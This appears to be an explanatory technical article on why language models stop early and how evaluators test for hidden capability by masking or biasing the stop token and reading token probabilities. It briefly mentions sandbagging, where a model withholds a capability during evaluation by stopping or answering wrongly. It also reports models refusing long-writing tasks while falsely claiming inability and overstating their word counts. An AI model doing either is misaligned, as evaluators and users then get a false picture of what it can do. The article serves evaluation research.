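# Testing for hidden capability in language models that stop early, by forcing continuation and reading token probabilities

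## What is early stopping, and when could it hide a capability?

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. Each piece is a token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model picks it from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of entries. One of those entries is a stop token, usually the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and when the model picks it the output is over. Early stopping happens when a model picks the stop token before its output contains everything the task calls for: a list of eight items breaks off after four, or a 10,000-word article ends after 1,500 words. (In machine learning the phrase also refers to halting a model's training before it overfits, which is a separate matter.)

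When a model produces a short output, it may have had nothing more to write, or it may have been able to continue and stopped anyway. The text looks the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from the text alone whether the model could have written more.

### How a model writes, and how it stops

Before each token the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, then

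P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so whatever goes to one token comes away from the others. A decoding rule then makes the choice. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.1 comes up about one time in ten. The chosen token joins the text, the model reads the longer text, and the cycle repeats.

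By the chain rule, the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, sets this out for translation systems. Generation ends when the model produces the stop token. Recent mathematical treatments use the same description. *Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stop token as one item in the vocabulary, after which only padding can follow, and *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (2026) defines the length of an output as the first step at which the stop token appears. Length therefore results from a series of choices between continuing and stopping, rather than from a separate setting.

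The stop probability is the probability a model assigns to the stop token at a given position. Outside influences can shift it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) studied service providers that inflate the number of tokens in a response and found that this manipulation sharply lowered the average stop probability.

Suppose a user asks a model to name the planets in order from the Sun. The model has written "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars", and the next token has a 0.9 probability of being the stop token and 0.08 of being a comma, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.02. Greedy decoding always ends the list here, while sampling ends it in nine runs out of ten and continues with a comma in most of the others. The stop token's logit is only about 2.4 higher than the comma's, so adding 2.5 to the comma's logit would make greedy decoding continue the list.

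At every step, the model assigns a probability to the stop token as well as to every other token. Under sampling, even a small stop probability makes long outputs unlikely, because the output can end at any step. If that probability is 0.01 at every step, fewer than one output in a hundred gets past 500 tokens.

### Right content, wrong ending

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) separated two skills that a complete answer requires, producing the right content and knowing when to end the sequence. Common grading methods test both at once. An exact-match score, for example, gives a point only if the output equals the full reference answer. The model that stops at Mars gets zero, as does one that writes "Mercury, Mars, Moon" and one that lists all eight planets correctly but then adds Pluto. A model that lacks only the second skill therefore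 scores no better than one that knows no astronomy.

To get around this, researchers have either checked whether the output matches the opening of the reference answer or used a length oracle, which blocks the stop token and cuts the output at the correct or best-scoring length. A length oracle measures only content, but it uses information that no ordinary user has, because the evaluator must consult the reference answer to know where to cut.

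Training can also improve what a model writes without teaching it when to stop. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) adapted LLaVA-Med, a model that writes about medical images, to two collections of chest X-ray reports. Before adaptation, the model tended to write too little on one collection and far too much on the other. Training that focused on words for pathologies improved the content, but the model still gave the stop token little probability at the point where the reference reports end. The stop token's probability showed a clear peak there only once the training targeted that token.

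A model has a hidden capability if it can do something but does not show it under ordinary generation. If the capability is absent, no elicitation (an attempt to get a model's best performance) would bring it out without substantial new training. A second model might also give the stop token 0.9 after "Mars", but spread the other 0.1 thinly over thousands of unrelated tokens. Greedy decoding would produce the same four planets from both models. Unlike the second model, the one that gives the comma 0.08 at least has a sensible way to continue its list, and generating a few more tokens would show whether Jupiter follows.

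Some early stops are also useful. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system that switches between two models while generating a text to make the writing more varied. When its developers tuned it more aggressively for variety, it ended its outputs early more often because one of the models emitted the stop token prematurely. This unintended behavior risked cutting off valid text, but it also kept the system from sliding into incoherent repetition.

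Early stopping has at least five possible causes: sequence scoring that favors short outputs, short examples in training, training that rewards saying less, training to withhold content, and not knowing how to continue. Only the last implies that the model lacks the capability. Any of the others can make a model stop early while leaving its ability to produce the rest of the content intact.

### The bias of sequence scores toward short outputs

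The most exact measurements come from machine translation in the late 2010s. Translation systems of that time usually searched for the output with the highest total score, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(stop | y, x)

Here x is the source sentence and y is the translation. There are too many possible translations to score them all, so the systems used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step and discards the rest. It was an open question how often beam search missed the highest-scoring translation.

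Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find a translation model's best-scoring output. Every token has a probability below 1, so each added token lowers the total score. Once a partial translation scores below the best complete translation found so far, no continuation can score higher than that translation, and the search can drop every output that begins that way. The search tries the stop token first at each position, which produces complete translations early and allows more outputs to be dropped. They ran it with a standard Transformer model on an English–German test set of 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the best-scoring output was an empty translation, containing only the stop token.

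| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where the search missed the best score | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search produced good translations because it failed to find the highest-scoring output. The empty output scored highest more often as source sentences got longer, and almost always for those of more than 40 tokens. Three other architectures also scored the empty output highest, for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences.

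Murray and Chiang (2018) had already explained the mechanism in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*. An output that ends at once keeps its score, while a longer output loses score with each token it adds. The score of the early stop therefore limits how much a longer output can lose in total and still rank higher, and the model has to get this limit right before it has written a word. In their example, the correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The empty translation scores −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by the third step.

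If the logarithms are natural, −10.1 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 24,000, so this model would almost never stop immediately under sampling. But the correct translation has 12 tokens plus the stop token, and its total log probability exceeds −10.1 only if the geometric mean of those 13 token probabilities is above about 0.46. A good model can easily fall short of that, because at many positions several wordings are equally acceptable and the probability is split between them.

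Ordinary beam search avoids this problem by accident, because its beam is narrow. In the example, the stop token ranks 622nd among the candidates for the first position, so a beam of 10 discards it immediately, while a beam of 1,000 keeps it. When Murray and Chiang widened the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000, its BLEU score fell from 24.9 to 3.7, and 37.3% of its outputs were empty.

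They fixed this by adding a constant reward γ for each word, so that an output with m words and score s gets s + γm. They tuned γ on a small set of sentences, raising it when the outputs were too short and lowering it when they were too long. With the beam at 1,000, the reward raised BLEU by 22 points, back to 25.7. Because γ carries no information about Russian or English, this is strong evidence that the translations were already available in the model. With the beam at 10, a setting people used in practice, the reward added only 1.6 points, so the bias was hiding fairly little there.

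Stahlberg and Byrne also tested exact search with constraints to prevent early stopping. They first required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. The best-scoring outputs then clustered at a length ratio between 0.3 and 0.5, so the minimum length had mostly just delayed the premature ending. Fixing the length exactly worked better. On the 48.3% of the test set used for this comparison, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU at the length of the beam-search output, equal to beam search, and 37.9 at the length of the reference translation. The run at reference length is a length oracle, and it shows that the highest-scoring output of the right length was a good translation. Dividing each score by the output's length, a common correction, raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still below plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such corrections don't fix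 the underlying modelling problem.

Researchers disagreed about whether the empty outputs showed a problem with the model at all. Stahlberg and Byrne called them a massive failure of the model to account for the meaning of the source sentence. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argued that even a perfectly trained model could give its highest probability to an empty or otherwise useless output. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is a random pick from ten bad outputs, each bad output has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. That makes it more probable than any single good abstract, although sampling would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws. Their measurements fit this account. In a Chinese–English system, the empty translation became less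 probable as source sentences got longer, but it was more often the most probable output, because the number of acceptable translations grew faster than the empty translation's probability fell.

They also found the effect in larger models. The empty output scored best for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, and for 16% and 7.7% in two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. In their translation and story-writing models, the best output of a fixed length was nearly always fluent and on topic if that length was long enough for a full sentence. However, they tested only lengths up to 12 tokens because exact search required too much computation beyond that.

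The score bias does little to explain why a chatbot stops early. Greedy decoding and sampling choose one token at a time and never compare a finished short output with a finished long one. If a chatbot using either method stops after 300 words, the method chose the stop token at that position. It did so because of how developers trained the model.

### Short examples in training

Developers usually turn a general text model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example requests and answers, which also teach it how long its answers should be. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, although models of this kind could read inputs of 100,000 tokens.

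To find the cause, Bai and colleagues trained the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a set of 180,000 examples. They removed examples with answers longer than 500 words from the first version, 1,000 from the second and 2,000 from the third. The resulting models reached maximum lengths of about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The 1,000-word limit kept 98% of the examples and the 2,000-word limit kept 99.9%, so including about 2% more of the examples roughly doubled the model's maximum length.

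There is direct evidence that GPT-4o, one of the systems tested, could have written more. Bai and colleagues had it plan a long text and then write the paragraphs one at a time, with the earlier paragraphs in view. Its output rose from about 2,000 words to about 20,000 with no change to the model. On requests for more than 4,000 words, the quality score rose slightly, from 85.3 to 87.5, though GPT-4o was also the judge. The plan helped by splitting one long task into many short ones, so the result shows that GPT-4o could supply the content but leaves open whether it could have organised 20,000 words unaided.

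They used this procedure to make 6,000 long examples and mixed them into the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the mixture could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single response. Bai and colleagues describe this as unlocking an existing potential. But fine-tuning can also teach new abilities, so this experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden capability than the one with the unchanged GPT-4o. Bai and colleagues also took another 6,000 long texts from ordinary pretraining data, had a model invent a matching instruction for each, and trained on those. The resulting model did no better on long requests than one trained with no long examples. They attribute this to messy source texts and unnatural instructions. Evidently, long examples have to resemble real requests and answers to teach a model to keep writing.

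A year later, the output ceiling had risen for some models, and the reasons for stopping looked more mixed. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models and found that almost none reached the maximum output length their vendors claimed. Some could not sustain a long text. Others ended the response early or refused outright, sometimes falsely claiming that they could not follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues call these "lazy strategies", and they appeared in more than 10% of responses on average when the requested length was 8,192 words. When asked how many words they had written, models that fell short of a long target tended to overestimate. This is a fault in the ending skill, because a model that overcounts can stop too soon even when it could write much more.

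He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, tried to prevent early stopping. They asked models for a story in 100 sections with a target of about 20,000 words. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, wrote 445 words on average. They then blocked its stop token until the final section, suppressed closing phrases such as "I hope these...", and raised the logits of the next section's title whenever a new section was due. The same model then averaged 15,651 words. (The paper reports a 148% gain over the base model, but that figure matches the comparison with LongWriter-8B, a model fine-tuned for length that averaged 6,320 words. Compared with Qwen2.5-7B alone, the output is 35 times as long.) An automatic judge gave the long stories 86.7%, the same score it gave the short ones. The model could therefore write most of what was missing from its 445-word stories, although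 the method helped by supplying the section headings, which showed throughout what remained to be written. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the word counts are weak evidence about current systems.

### Rewards for brevity, training to withhold, and inability

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its own outputs, can set the length of its answers without showing it any examples. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used a length reward to encourage longer texts. For each request, another model estimated a suitable range, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Outputs inside the range received the full reward of 1, shorter outputs received their length divided by the lower limit, and the reward also shrank above the upper limit. The length score rose steadily over training, alongside a separate reward for writing quality.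 Conversely, a reward that favours short answers or penalises every risky detail raises the stop probability at points where the model still has something correct to add, as in image captioners trained to say less.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to withhold a capability, and a model might do so strategically during an evaluation, which is known as sandbagging. The model can withhold the capability by emitting a stop token or by giving a fluent wrong answer.

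The remaining cause is inability, which many long outputs show. He and colleagues attached special instructions to some sections, such as a keyword to include or a theme to follow. In the longest task, 100 of the 500 sections carried such instructions, and no model delivered more than 40 of them. In a 40-section diary task, Qwen2.5-3B wrote well-structured entries for about 1,500 tokens, then its attention to the prompt's instructions fell to almost nothing and it began to repeat itself. He and colleagues treat the fall in attention as a correlate of the failure and do not claim that it was the cause. A later stop token would only have meant more repetition. LongWriter-8B, which had learned to write at length, was correct on only 32.6% of the sections in a coding task, and many of its tokens were repeats.

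## How is a model made to continue past its stopping point?

An evaluator can get text from beyond an early stop by taking away the option of stopping. The model computes its logits as usual, and the evaluator changes them before the decoding rule picks a token, so the model itself stays the same. Masking is the strictest version and works like this:

1. List every token that can end the output.
2. Run the model on the text so far to get a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and save the original stop probability.
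3. Set the logit of every stop token to minus infinity.
4. Apply the temperature and any sampling filters, then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax.
5. Choose the next token, greedily or by sampling, and add it to the text.
6. Go back to step 2 until the output reaches a set length. Then cut the text there, or lift the mask and let the model end it.

The length oracle of Newman and colleagues uses this procedure, with a set length beyond that of any reference answer.

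Masking one stop token may not be enough, because many models have several, such as one that ends a document and another that ends a turn in a conversation. Suppose the first has a probability of 0.60 and the second 0.30. Masking only the first raises the second to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so the output will probably still end there. Software can also end an output regardless of the stop probability, either when a chosen phrase appears or when the output reaches a token limit. In the sampling settings of vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, the default limit is 16 tokens, and an evaluator who overlooks it could mistake the cut for early stopping.

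Since exp(−∞) = 0, a masked stop token contributes nothing to the sum in the softmax. If the stop probability was s, the other tokens shared 1 − s between them, and rescaling turns each probability p into

p / (1 − s)

If the stop token has probability s = 0.90, masking it makes every other token ten times as probable. The ratios between those tokens' probabilities stay the same, so masking adds no information about what should come next.

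The mask also has to come before the sampling filters, which remove improbable tokens to keep sampled text sensible. Some of these filters compare each token with the most probable one. The min-p filter, as Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes it, keeps only tokens whose probability exceeds a set fraction of the top token's. Suppose the stop token has a probability of 0.90, token A has 0.08 and token B has 0.02, and the fraction is 0.05. If the filter runs first, the cutoff is 0.045, so it removes B, and masking the stop token then leaves A with a probability of 1. If the mask comes first, A has 0.80 and B has 0.20, the cutoff is 0.04, and the filter keeps both. With a fraction of 0.1, filtering first removes A as well, and the mask then leaves no token to choose.

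### Biasing the stop token and inserting a cue word

Instead of ruling out the stop token, an evaluator can add a negative number b to its logit. This multiplies the odds of stopping by e^b, and the new stop probability is

s′ = s·e^b / (s·e^b + 1 − s)

Suppose the stop token has a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. Adding a bias of b = −3 to its logit multiplies the odds by e^−3 ≈ 0.0498, which lowers them to 0.448 and the probability to about 0.31. The other tokens share the remaining 0.69 and keep their original proportions, as they would under masking, which is the limit as b goes to minus infinity.

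A moderate bias preserves some of the model's own predictions about where an output can end. A bias of −3 lowers a stop probability of 0.999 only to 0.98, so the output continues past less certain endings but still stops at nearly certain ones. A mask prevents stopping at either. However, the evaluator has to choose the bias, and a value that is strong enough for one prompt may do nothing for another. If the software adds the bias and then divides all logits by a temperature of 0.5, a bias of −3 acts like −6. Temperature doesn't affect a mask, because minus infinity divided by any temperature is still minus infinity.

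Under greedy decoding, a bias has no effect until it is large enough to change which token has the highest logit. In the planets example, it must exceed the gap of about 2.4 between the logits of the stop token and the comma.

A third method is to let the model choose to stop, replace the stop token with a cue word such as "Wait", and have the model continue from the longer text. With masking and biasing, the model still chooses the next word, whereas the evaluator may insert a cue word that the model gave almost no probability. The cue word can also act as a hint, since "Wait" suggests that something in the earlier text is wrong, while "Next," would suggest that something is missing. A better answer could therefore come from the extra text or from the hint.

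### Settings in open-source libraries

Common libraries have most of this built in. The table lists settings from vLLM and from Transformers, the library that Hugging Face maintains.

| Setting | Documented by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `min_tokens` | vLLM | Blocks the EOS token and any other listed stop token until the output has this many tokens |
| `min_new_tokens` | Hugging Face | Sets the EOS logit to minus infinity until the output has this many tokens |
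| `min_length` | Hugging Face | Does the same, but usually counts the prompt as part of the length |
| `logit_bias` | vLLM | Adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens |
| `sequence_bias` | Hugging Face | Adds a number to the logit of a token, or of the last token in a chosen sequence |
| `ignore_eos` | vLLM | Lets the model emit the EOS token and keeps generating after it |
| `prefix_allowed_tokens_fn` | Hugging Face | Limits the next token to a list that depends on the text so far, which can force a cue word |

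Some settings for continuing past the stopping point differ in ways that can spoil a test. For most language models, `min_length` includes the prompt, so a minimum of 100 tokens has no effect after a 200-token prompt. The `logit_bias` setting accepts values down to −100. Applying that value to the stop token multiplies the odds of stopping by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which in practice masks the token.

Despite its name, `ignore_eos` still lets the model pick the EOS token, which then becomes part of the text the model uses to choose what comes next. The model is therefore continuing a text that contains its own end marker, rather than an unfinished text as it would under masking. This makes the setting a poor test of whether the model could have finished the answer. Developers mostly use it to measure speed, where the content hardly matters. SambaNova's *Extended token generation*, a guide to the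 company's serving software, recommends it for benchmarks that need outputs of a fixed length. In that software, an administrator must first enable the setting. Otherwise, the server ignores the request without an error, and the outputs end where they always did. An evaluator can catch this by checking that every output runs to the token limit.

If the built-in settings aren't enough, an evaluator can write a custom rule that edits the logits at each step. NVIDIA's *dynamo.logits_processing* describes a single interface for such rules that works with three serving engines, including vLLM. One of its examples forces a fixed series of tokens and then the EOS token. To insert a cue word, an evaluator would let the model choose freely after the series instead of forcing the EOS token.

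The Transformers library can return two sets of numbers for each step, `logits` and `scores`. The `scores` are the values after all edits, so a masked stop token has a score of minus infinity. Only the `logits`, which are recorded before the edits, show how likely the model was to stop.

### Why masking differs from the model's own longer outputs

It is tempting to read forced continuation as what the model writes when it writes more. In general it isn't, and two tokens are enough to show why. Take the same position as before:

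| Next token | Probability | Chance that the model continues after it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.90 | – |
| A | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.90 |

A might be an emoji, after which this model nearly always stops, and B might be a line break, which usually leads to another paragraph. Masking divides their probabilities, 0.08 and 0.02, by their total, 0.10, which gives A an 80% chance of being picked and B a 20% chance.

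Another approach is to sample from the model many times without masking and keep only the outputs that run for at least two tokens past this position. An output that begins with A and continues has a probability of 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004; for B, the probability is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. B therefore comes first in 0.018/0.022, or 82%, of the longer outputs, whereas masking makes A four times as likely as B.

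The difference comes from what each method conditions on. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a token x among outputs of at least n tokens is

P(x | length ≥ n) = P(x) · P(length ≥ n | x) / P(length ≥ n)

Masking uses P(x) but omits P(length ≥ n | x), the probability that a text beginning with x reaches at least length n. It changes one position at a time, without accounting for how each token affects that probability.

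This can hide a capability. If the missing part of an answer follows B, four out of five sampled runs under the mask still choose A, and greedy decoding always does. After A, the model would stop with a probability of 0.95, so the next forced token is drawn from the remaining 0.05. The resulting text may be poor even though the model writes a good paragraph whenever it chooses B. A failed forced continuation is therefore weaker evidence that the capability is absent than it appears, at least when the evaluator has tried only one path.

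Sampling normally and discarding the short outputs avoids the distortion, but only 2.2% of outputs in the example are long enough. The evaluator therefore needs about 45 samples for each one kept, and that number grows quickly with the required length. A correction that takes less compute is to weight each masked run by the product of (1 − s) over its positions, using the stop probabilities saved in step 2. A run through A gets a weight of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and a run through B gets 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Multiplying by how often each occurs, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.004 and 0.018 again. Over hundreds of tokens, the weights become very unequal, so a few runs determine the result.

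A soft bias gives results in between. With b = −3 at both positions, about 42% of outputs reach two tokens, and B comes first in 33% of those. B's share rises towards 82% as the bias approaches zero, but long outputs become rare. Making the bias more negative produces more long outputs, until every output is long and B's share has fallen to 20%. A stronger bias therefore gives an evaluator more long outputs, but they less closely resemble the ones the model would write by itself.

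### One greedy run for many biases

Testing 20 values of b would seem to require 20 runs. Under greedy decoding a single run is enough, as Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, showed in a study of models that describe images. The evaluator generates a text with some starting bias b₀ and records two numbers at each step t, both from the model's unbiased probabilities. One is the log-probability of the stop token, ℓₜ(stop). The other is mₜ, the highest log-probability among all other tokens. For any bias b that is at least b₀, the greedy output is the recorded text, cut at the first step where

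ℓₜ(stop) + b ≥ mₜ

The bias changes only the stop token's logit, so it never changes which of the other tokens ranks highest. If the stop token does not rank highest under b, it does not rank highest under the lower bias b₀ either, so both runs pick the same token. They then have the same text, and therefore the same logits, at the next step, where the same reasoning applies. When the stop token first ranks highest under b, that run ends, and its text up to that point matches the recorded run.

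Suppose an evaluator runs the planets prompt with a bias of −10. The stop token leads the best alternative by 2.4 after "Mars" and by 6 after "Neptune", and it doesn't lead anywhere else. A bias between −2.4 and 0 would give the four-planet list, and one between −6 and −2.4 would give all eight planets. Below −6, the text would continue past Neptune. The evaluator can get all these outputs from the one recorded run by cutting its text at the right points.

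Lee calls the relation between bias and performance a stopping curve. When Lee checked the shortcut against direct generation, the cut texts matched token for token on all 16 images at each of five positive biases. Runs that started from a bias of −10 also matched on all 16 images tested, for the base model and for each fine-tuned version. Batch size slightly affects how computers round numbers, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. Between batches of 32 and 16, the unbiased captions were identical for as few as 397 of 500 images with one model and for all 500 with another. This changed reported gains by at most 0.15 points, but all runs for a stopping curve should still use the same batch size.

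The identity fails for sampling because the chosen token depends on all the probabilities, not just on which token ranks first. A typical sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. Changing the stop probability moves the boundaries between shares, so the same random number can select a different token, and the two texts then diverge. Lee notes that other decoding methods need a separate run for each bias.

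With plain sampling, the evaluator can avoid this by splitting each step into two draws. One draw picks a word from the masked probabilities, which are the same for every bias b, and the other decides whether the biased model would have stopped first. A single masked run then gives a valid random sample for each b. These samples won't match an ordinary sampler's output for the same random seed, and the method fails when a filter such as min-p is active, because the filter's cutoff can depend on the stop probability.

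### How forced text degenerates

A model forced to keep writing may have nothing to add, and it most often repeats itself. When Lee pushed three captioning models past their endings, 94% to 96% of the objects mentioned in the new text belonged to categories the caption had already named, though a second mention could refer to another object of the same kind. For one of the models, the bias that came closest to matching the base model's coverage of objects was so strong that 85% of captions reached the 512-token limit. vLLM's documentation describes the extreme form, in which a model repeats a few characters until it reaches the maximum length. vLLM can detect such loops and end the output.

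Newman and colleagues found a possible reason why small models repeat themselves when the stop token is blocked. Once the stop token became the most probable prediction, the model's hidden state, the internal vector from which it computes the next token, stayed in almost the same place. They call a region where this happens a length attractor. A model whose hidden state barely moves will keep making similar predictions, so blocking the stop token there can produce the same few words again and again. Their experiments don't settle whether large current models get stuck in the same way.

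The usual remedies for repetition have side effects. The Transformers library can forbid any sequence of n tokens from appearing twice, and Hugging Face warns that with n = 2 an article about New York might be able to name the city only once. This setting could make a test of hidden capability fail by forbidding the correct continuation. The milder repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, by default including those in the prompt. In a long conversation the prompt contains the end-of-turn marker many times, so the penalty may also lower the stop token's score, adding a second, unintended bias against stopping.

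A model forced to continue can also drift off the task. In training data, an unrelated document often follows the end of a document, and a user message usually follows an assistant's turn, so the model will probably start writing one of these. The risk is greatest with `ignore_eos`, because the end marker stays in the text and a new document or turn normally follows it. Masking keeps the marker out, but the model may still begin a new title or a made-up question in ordinary text. Any answer after that point is to a different prompt, so the evaluator has to cut the text where the new document or turn begins.

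A model may also end its answer in words when it can't use the end-of-sequence token. In Lee's study, one model added a sentence beginning "Overall, the image captures a lovely moment" to a caption that already named a cake, a person and a tie. The sentence summed up the picture but named nothing new. Blocking such closing phrases one by one, as He and colleagues did, is an open-ended task because there are countless ways to end an answer.

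Even a fluent continuation can do harm by changing a complete answer. In an example from Hugging Face, a small model continues the prompt "A number:" with "one". With a minimum of two new tokens it writes "one thousand", and with a longer minimum it writes "one thousand, nine hundred and ninety-four". All three are numbers, so the longer outputs are not necessarily incorrect, as the documentation points out. If the prompt had been a sum with the answer 1, masking the stop token would have made a correct answer wrong.

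### When suppression damages the rest of the output

*Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found, using a text diffusion model, that the harm suppression does can depend on its form. Such a model starts with a row of blank positions, 256 in this test, and predicts a token for every position at once instead of writing from left to right. At each of 64 steps, the sampler kept the predictions with the highest confidence and blanked the others, keeping more each time until the final step filled the whole row. The sampler can keep end tokens early in this process, before the text in front of them exists, which makes the output too short.

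Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, to correct its own errors, then compared four ways of treating its two end tokens. The scores are the percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs that are run against tests.

| Treatment of end tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval | End token in first half of row | No end token at all |
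|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 64.5 | 36.0 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Model may predict them, but sampler doesn't keep them until the last step | 70.5 | 46.0 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Model can't predict them until the last step | 65.0 | 14.0 | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Model can't predict them at any step | 64.0 | 14.0 | 0.0% | 100% |

The gentler method leaves the end token in the model's predictions. When the end token is the most likely prediction at a position, the sampler leaves that position blank and predicts it again at the next step, when more of the surrounding text is in place. Setting the end token's probability to zero, as in the last two rows, makes the model predict a word there instead. If the confidence in that word is high enough, the word is added to the text and affects the predictions at all other positions.

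With the strict methods, the model solved 7 of 50 HumanEval problems (14.0%), compared with 23 (46.0%) with the gentler method and 18 (36.0%) without suppression. Missing end tokens can't be the main reason for the low score, because it was the same whether 22.9% or 100% of outputs lacked one. In both cases the text filled nearly the whole row, and the filler probably broke the programs. A stray line can stop a program from running, while a grader of mathematics problems can often still find the final number, which would fit the small differences on GSM8K. Each treatment was run only once, so the gap between 23 and 18 could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 7 is harder to attribute to chance.

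In a model that writes from left to right, each token depends only on earlier ones, so forcing the model to continue can't change what it has already written. An evaluator can therefore score the text before the original stopping point separately from the continuation. In a diffusion model, suppressing the end token can change every position in the output, including the part the model would otherwise have got right, so the evaluator can't separate the two this way.

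## What do next-token probabilities show that the text does not?

A finished text contains only the token chosen at each step, not the probabilities of the alternatives. An evaluator who records those probabilities can see how close an output came to ending elsewhere or continuing differently. Unlike applying a mask or a bias, recording them doesn't change the output.

Four measurements are relevant to early stopping: the stop probability at each position, the ranking of the remaining tokens excluding the stop token, the probability of a reference answer, and the difference in log-probability between a correct continuation and a closely matched wrong one. The first two come from the model's own output, while the last two require the evaluator to supply text.

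### The stop probability and the tokens behind it

The stop probability shows how likely a response was to end where it did. *The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post about Google's small Gemma models, tracked it through the responses to 60 prompts, many of which asked the model to say nothing. In Gemma 3 1B, it stayed near zero for most of a response and then jumped. Sometimes it jumped without the response ending. In reply to "End this conversation immediately", the stop probability reached 61.3% after the model wrote "Okay, fine." Sampling picked a line break instead, and the stop probability fell back to zero as a new sentence began. In another response, it reached 77.3%, and the model still wrote 29 more tokens.

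The text of those two responses doesn't show that they nearly ended earlier. On most repeats of the first one, sampling would have stopped at "Okay, fine.", where the stop probability was 0.61, so the length of that output was partly luck. With a stop probability of 0.999, nearly every run would end at that point. These probabilities don't show why the model stops, since a complete answer, short training examples and training to withhold content can all produce 0.999.

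Evaluators can also misread the probabilities for technical reasons. Gemma has two end tokens, and one of them has a logit of minus infinity at every position, so an evaluator who tracks that one will always see zero. The token that ends a turn had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the first position, but a sampling filter had removed it, which at first looked like deliberate suppression. Adding 50 to its logit made the model stop at once, which showed that the logit was finite, because no finite bias can change a logit of minus infinity. Training on five examples that paired a request for silence with an empty response brought the stop probability on such requests to 86%, and ten examples brought it to 99.7%.

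If the evaluator ignores the stop token, the ranking of the other tokens shows whether the model has a sensible next token, such as the comma after "Mars" in the planets example. But the ranking covers only one token, so it can't show whether "Jupiter" would follow the comma. To find out, the evaluator must add the comma to the text, either by forcing the model to continue or by feeding it a finished answer.

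### Scoring an answer that the model did not write

Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text and recording the probability of each token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes joining the question to the reference answer and running the model once over both, so that each prediction depends on the reference tokens before it and not on the model's own choices. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies this to 50-token passages, adding the log-probabilities of the actual tokens to get the probability of the whole passage without generating any text.

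Suppose a five-token answer receives these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Bits, −log₂(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Whole answer | 0.019 | 5.68 |

The product of the five token probabilities is about 0.019, or one success in about 51 samples. Each bit halves the chance of success, so the third token, at 4.3 bits, lowers it the most. If the evaluator supplied that token, the model would produce the other four with probability 0.39.

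The chance of at least one success in k attempts is called pass@k. For a single problem, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) writes it as

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. With p = 0.019, 51 attempts succeed at least once in 63% of cases, and it takes 153 attempts to reach 95%. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) argues that this measure picks up a latent ability that a single attempt would miss, but limits k to 8 to save computation. Eight attempts at the answer above would succeed only 15% of the time, whereas one teacher-forced pass gives the 0.019 directly. Repeated sampling also rewards guessing. Someone who picks at random among four options will hit the right one within eight attempts 90% of the time.

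The one-in-51 figure holds for plain sampling at a temperature of 1. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.7 at the third position, greedy decoding never writes the answer. A sampler with a min-p fraction of 0.1 never writes it either, because the correct token falls below the cutoff of 0.07 and is discarded. To find the success rate of a particular product, an evaluator has to apply its temperature and filters before reading the probabilities.

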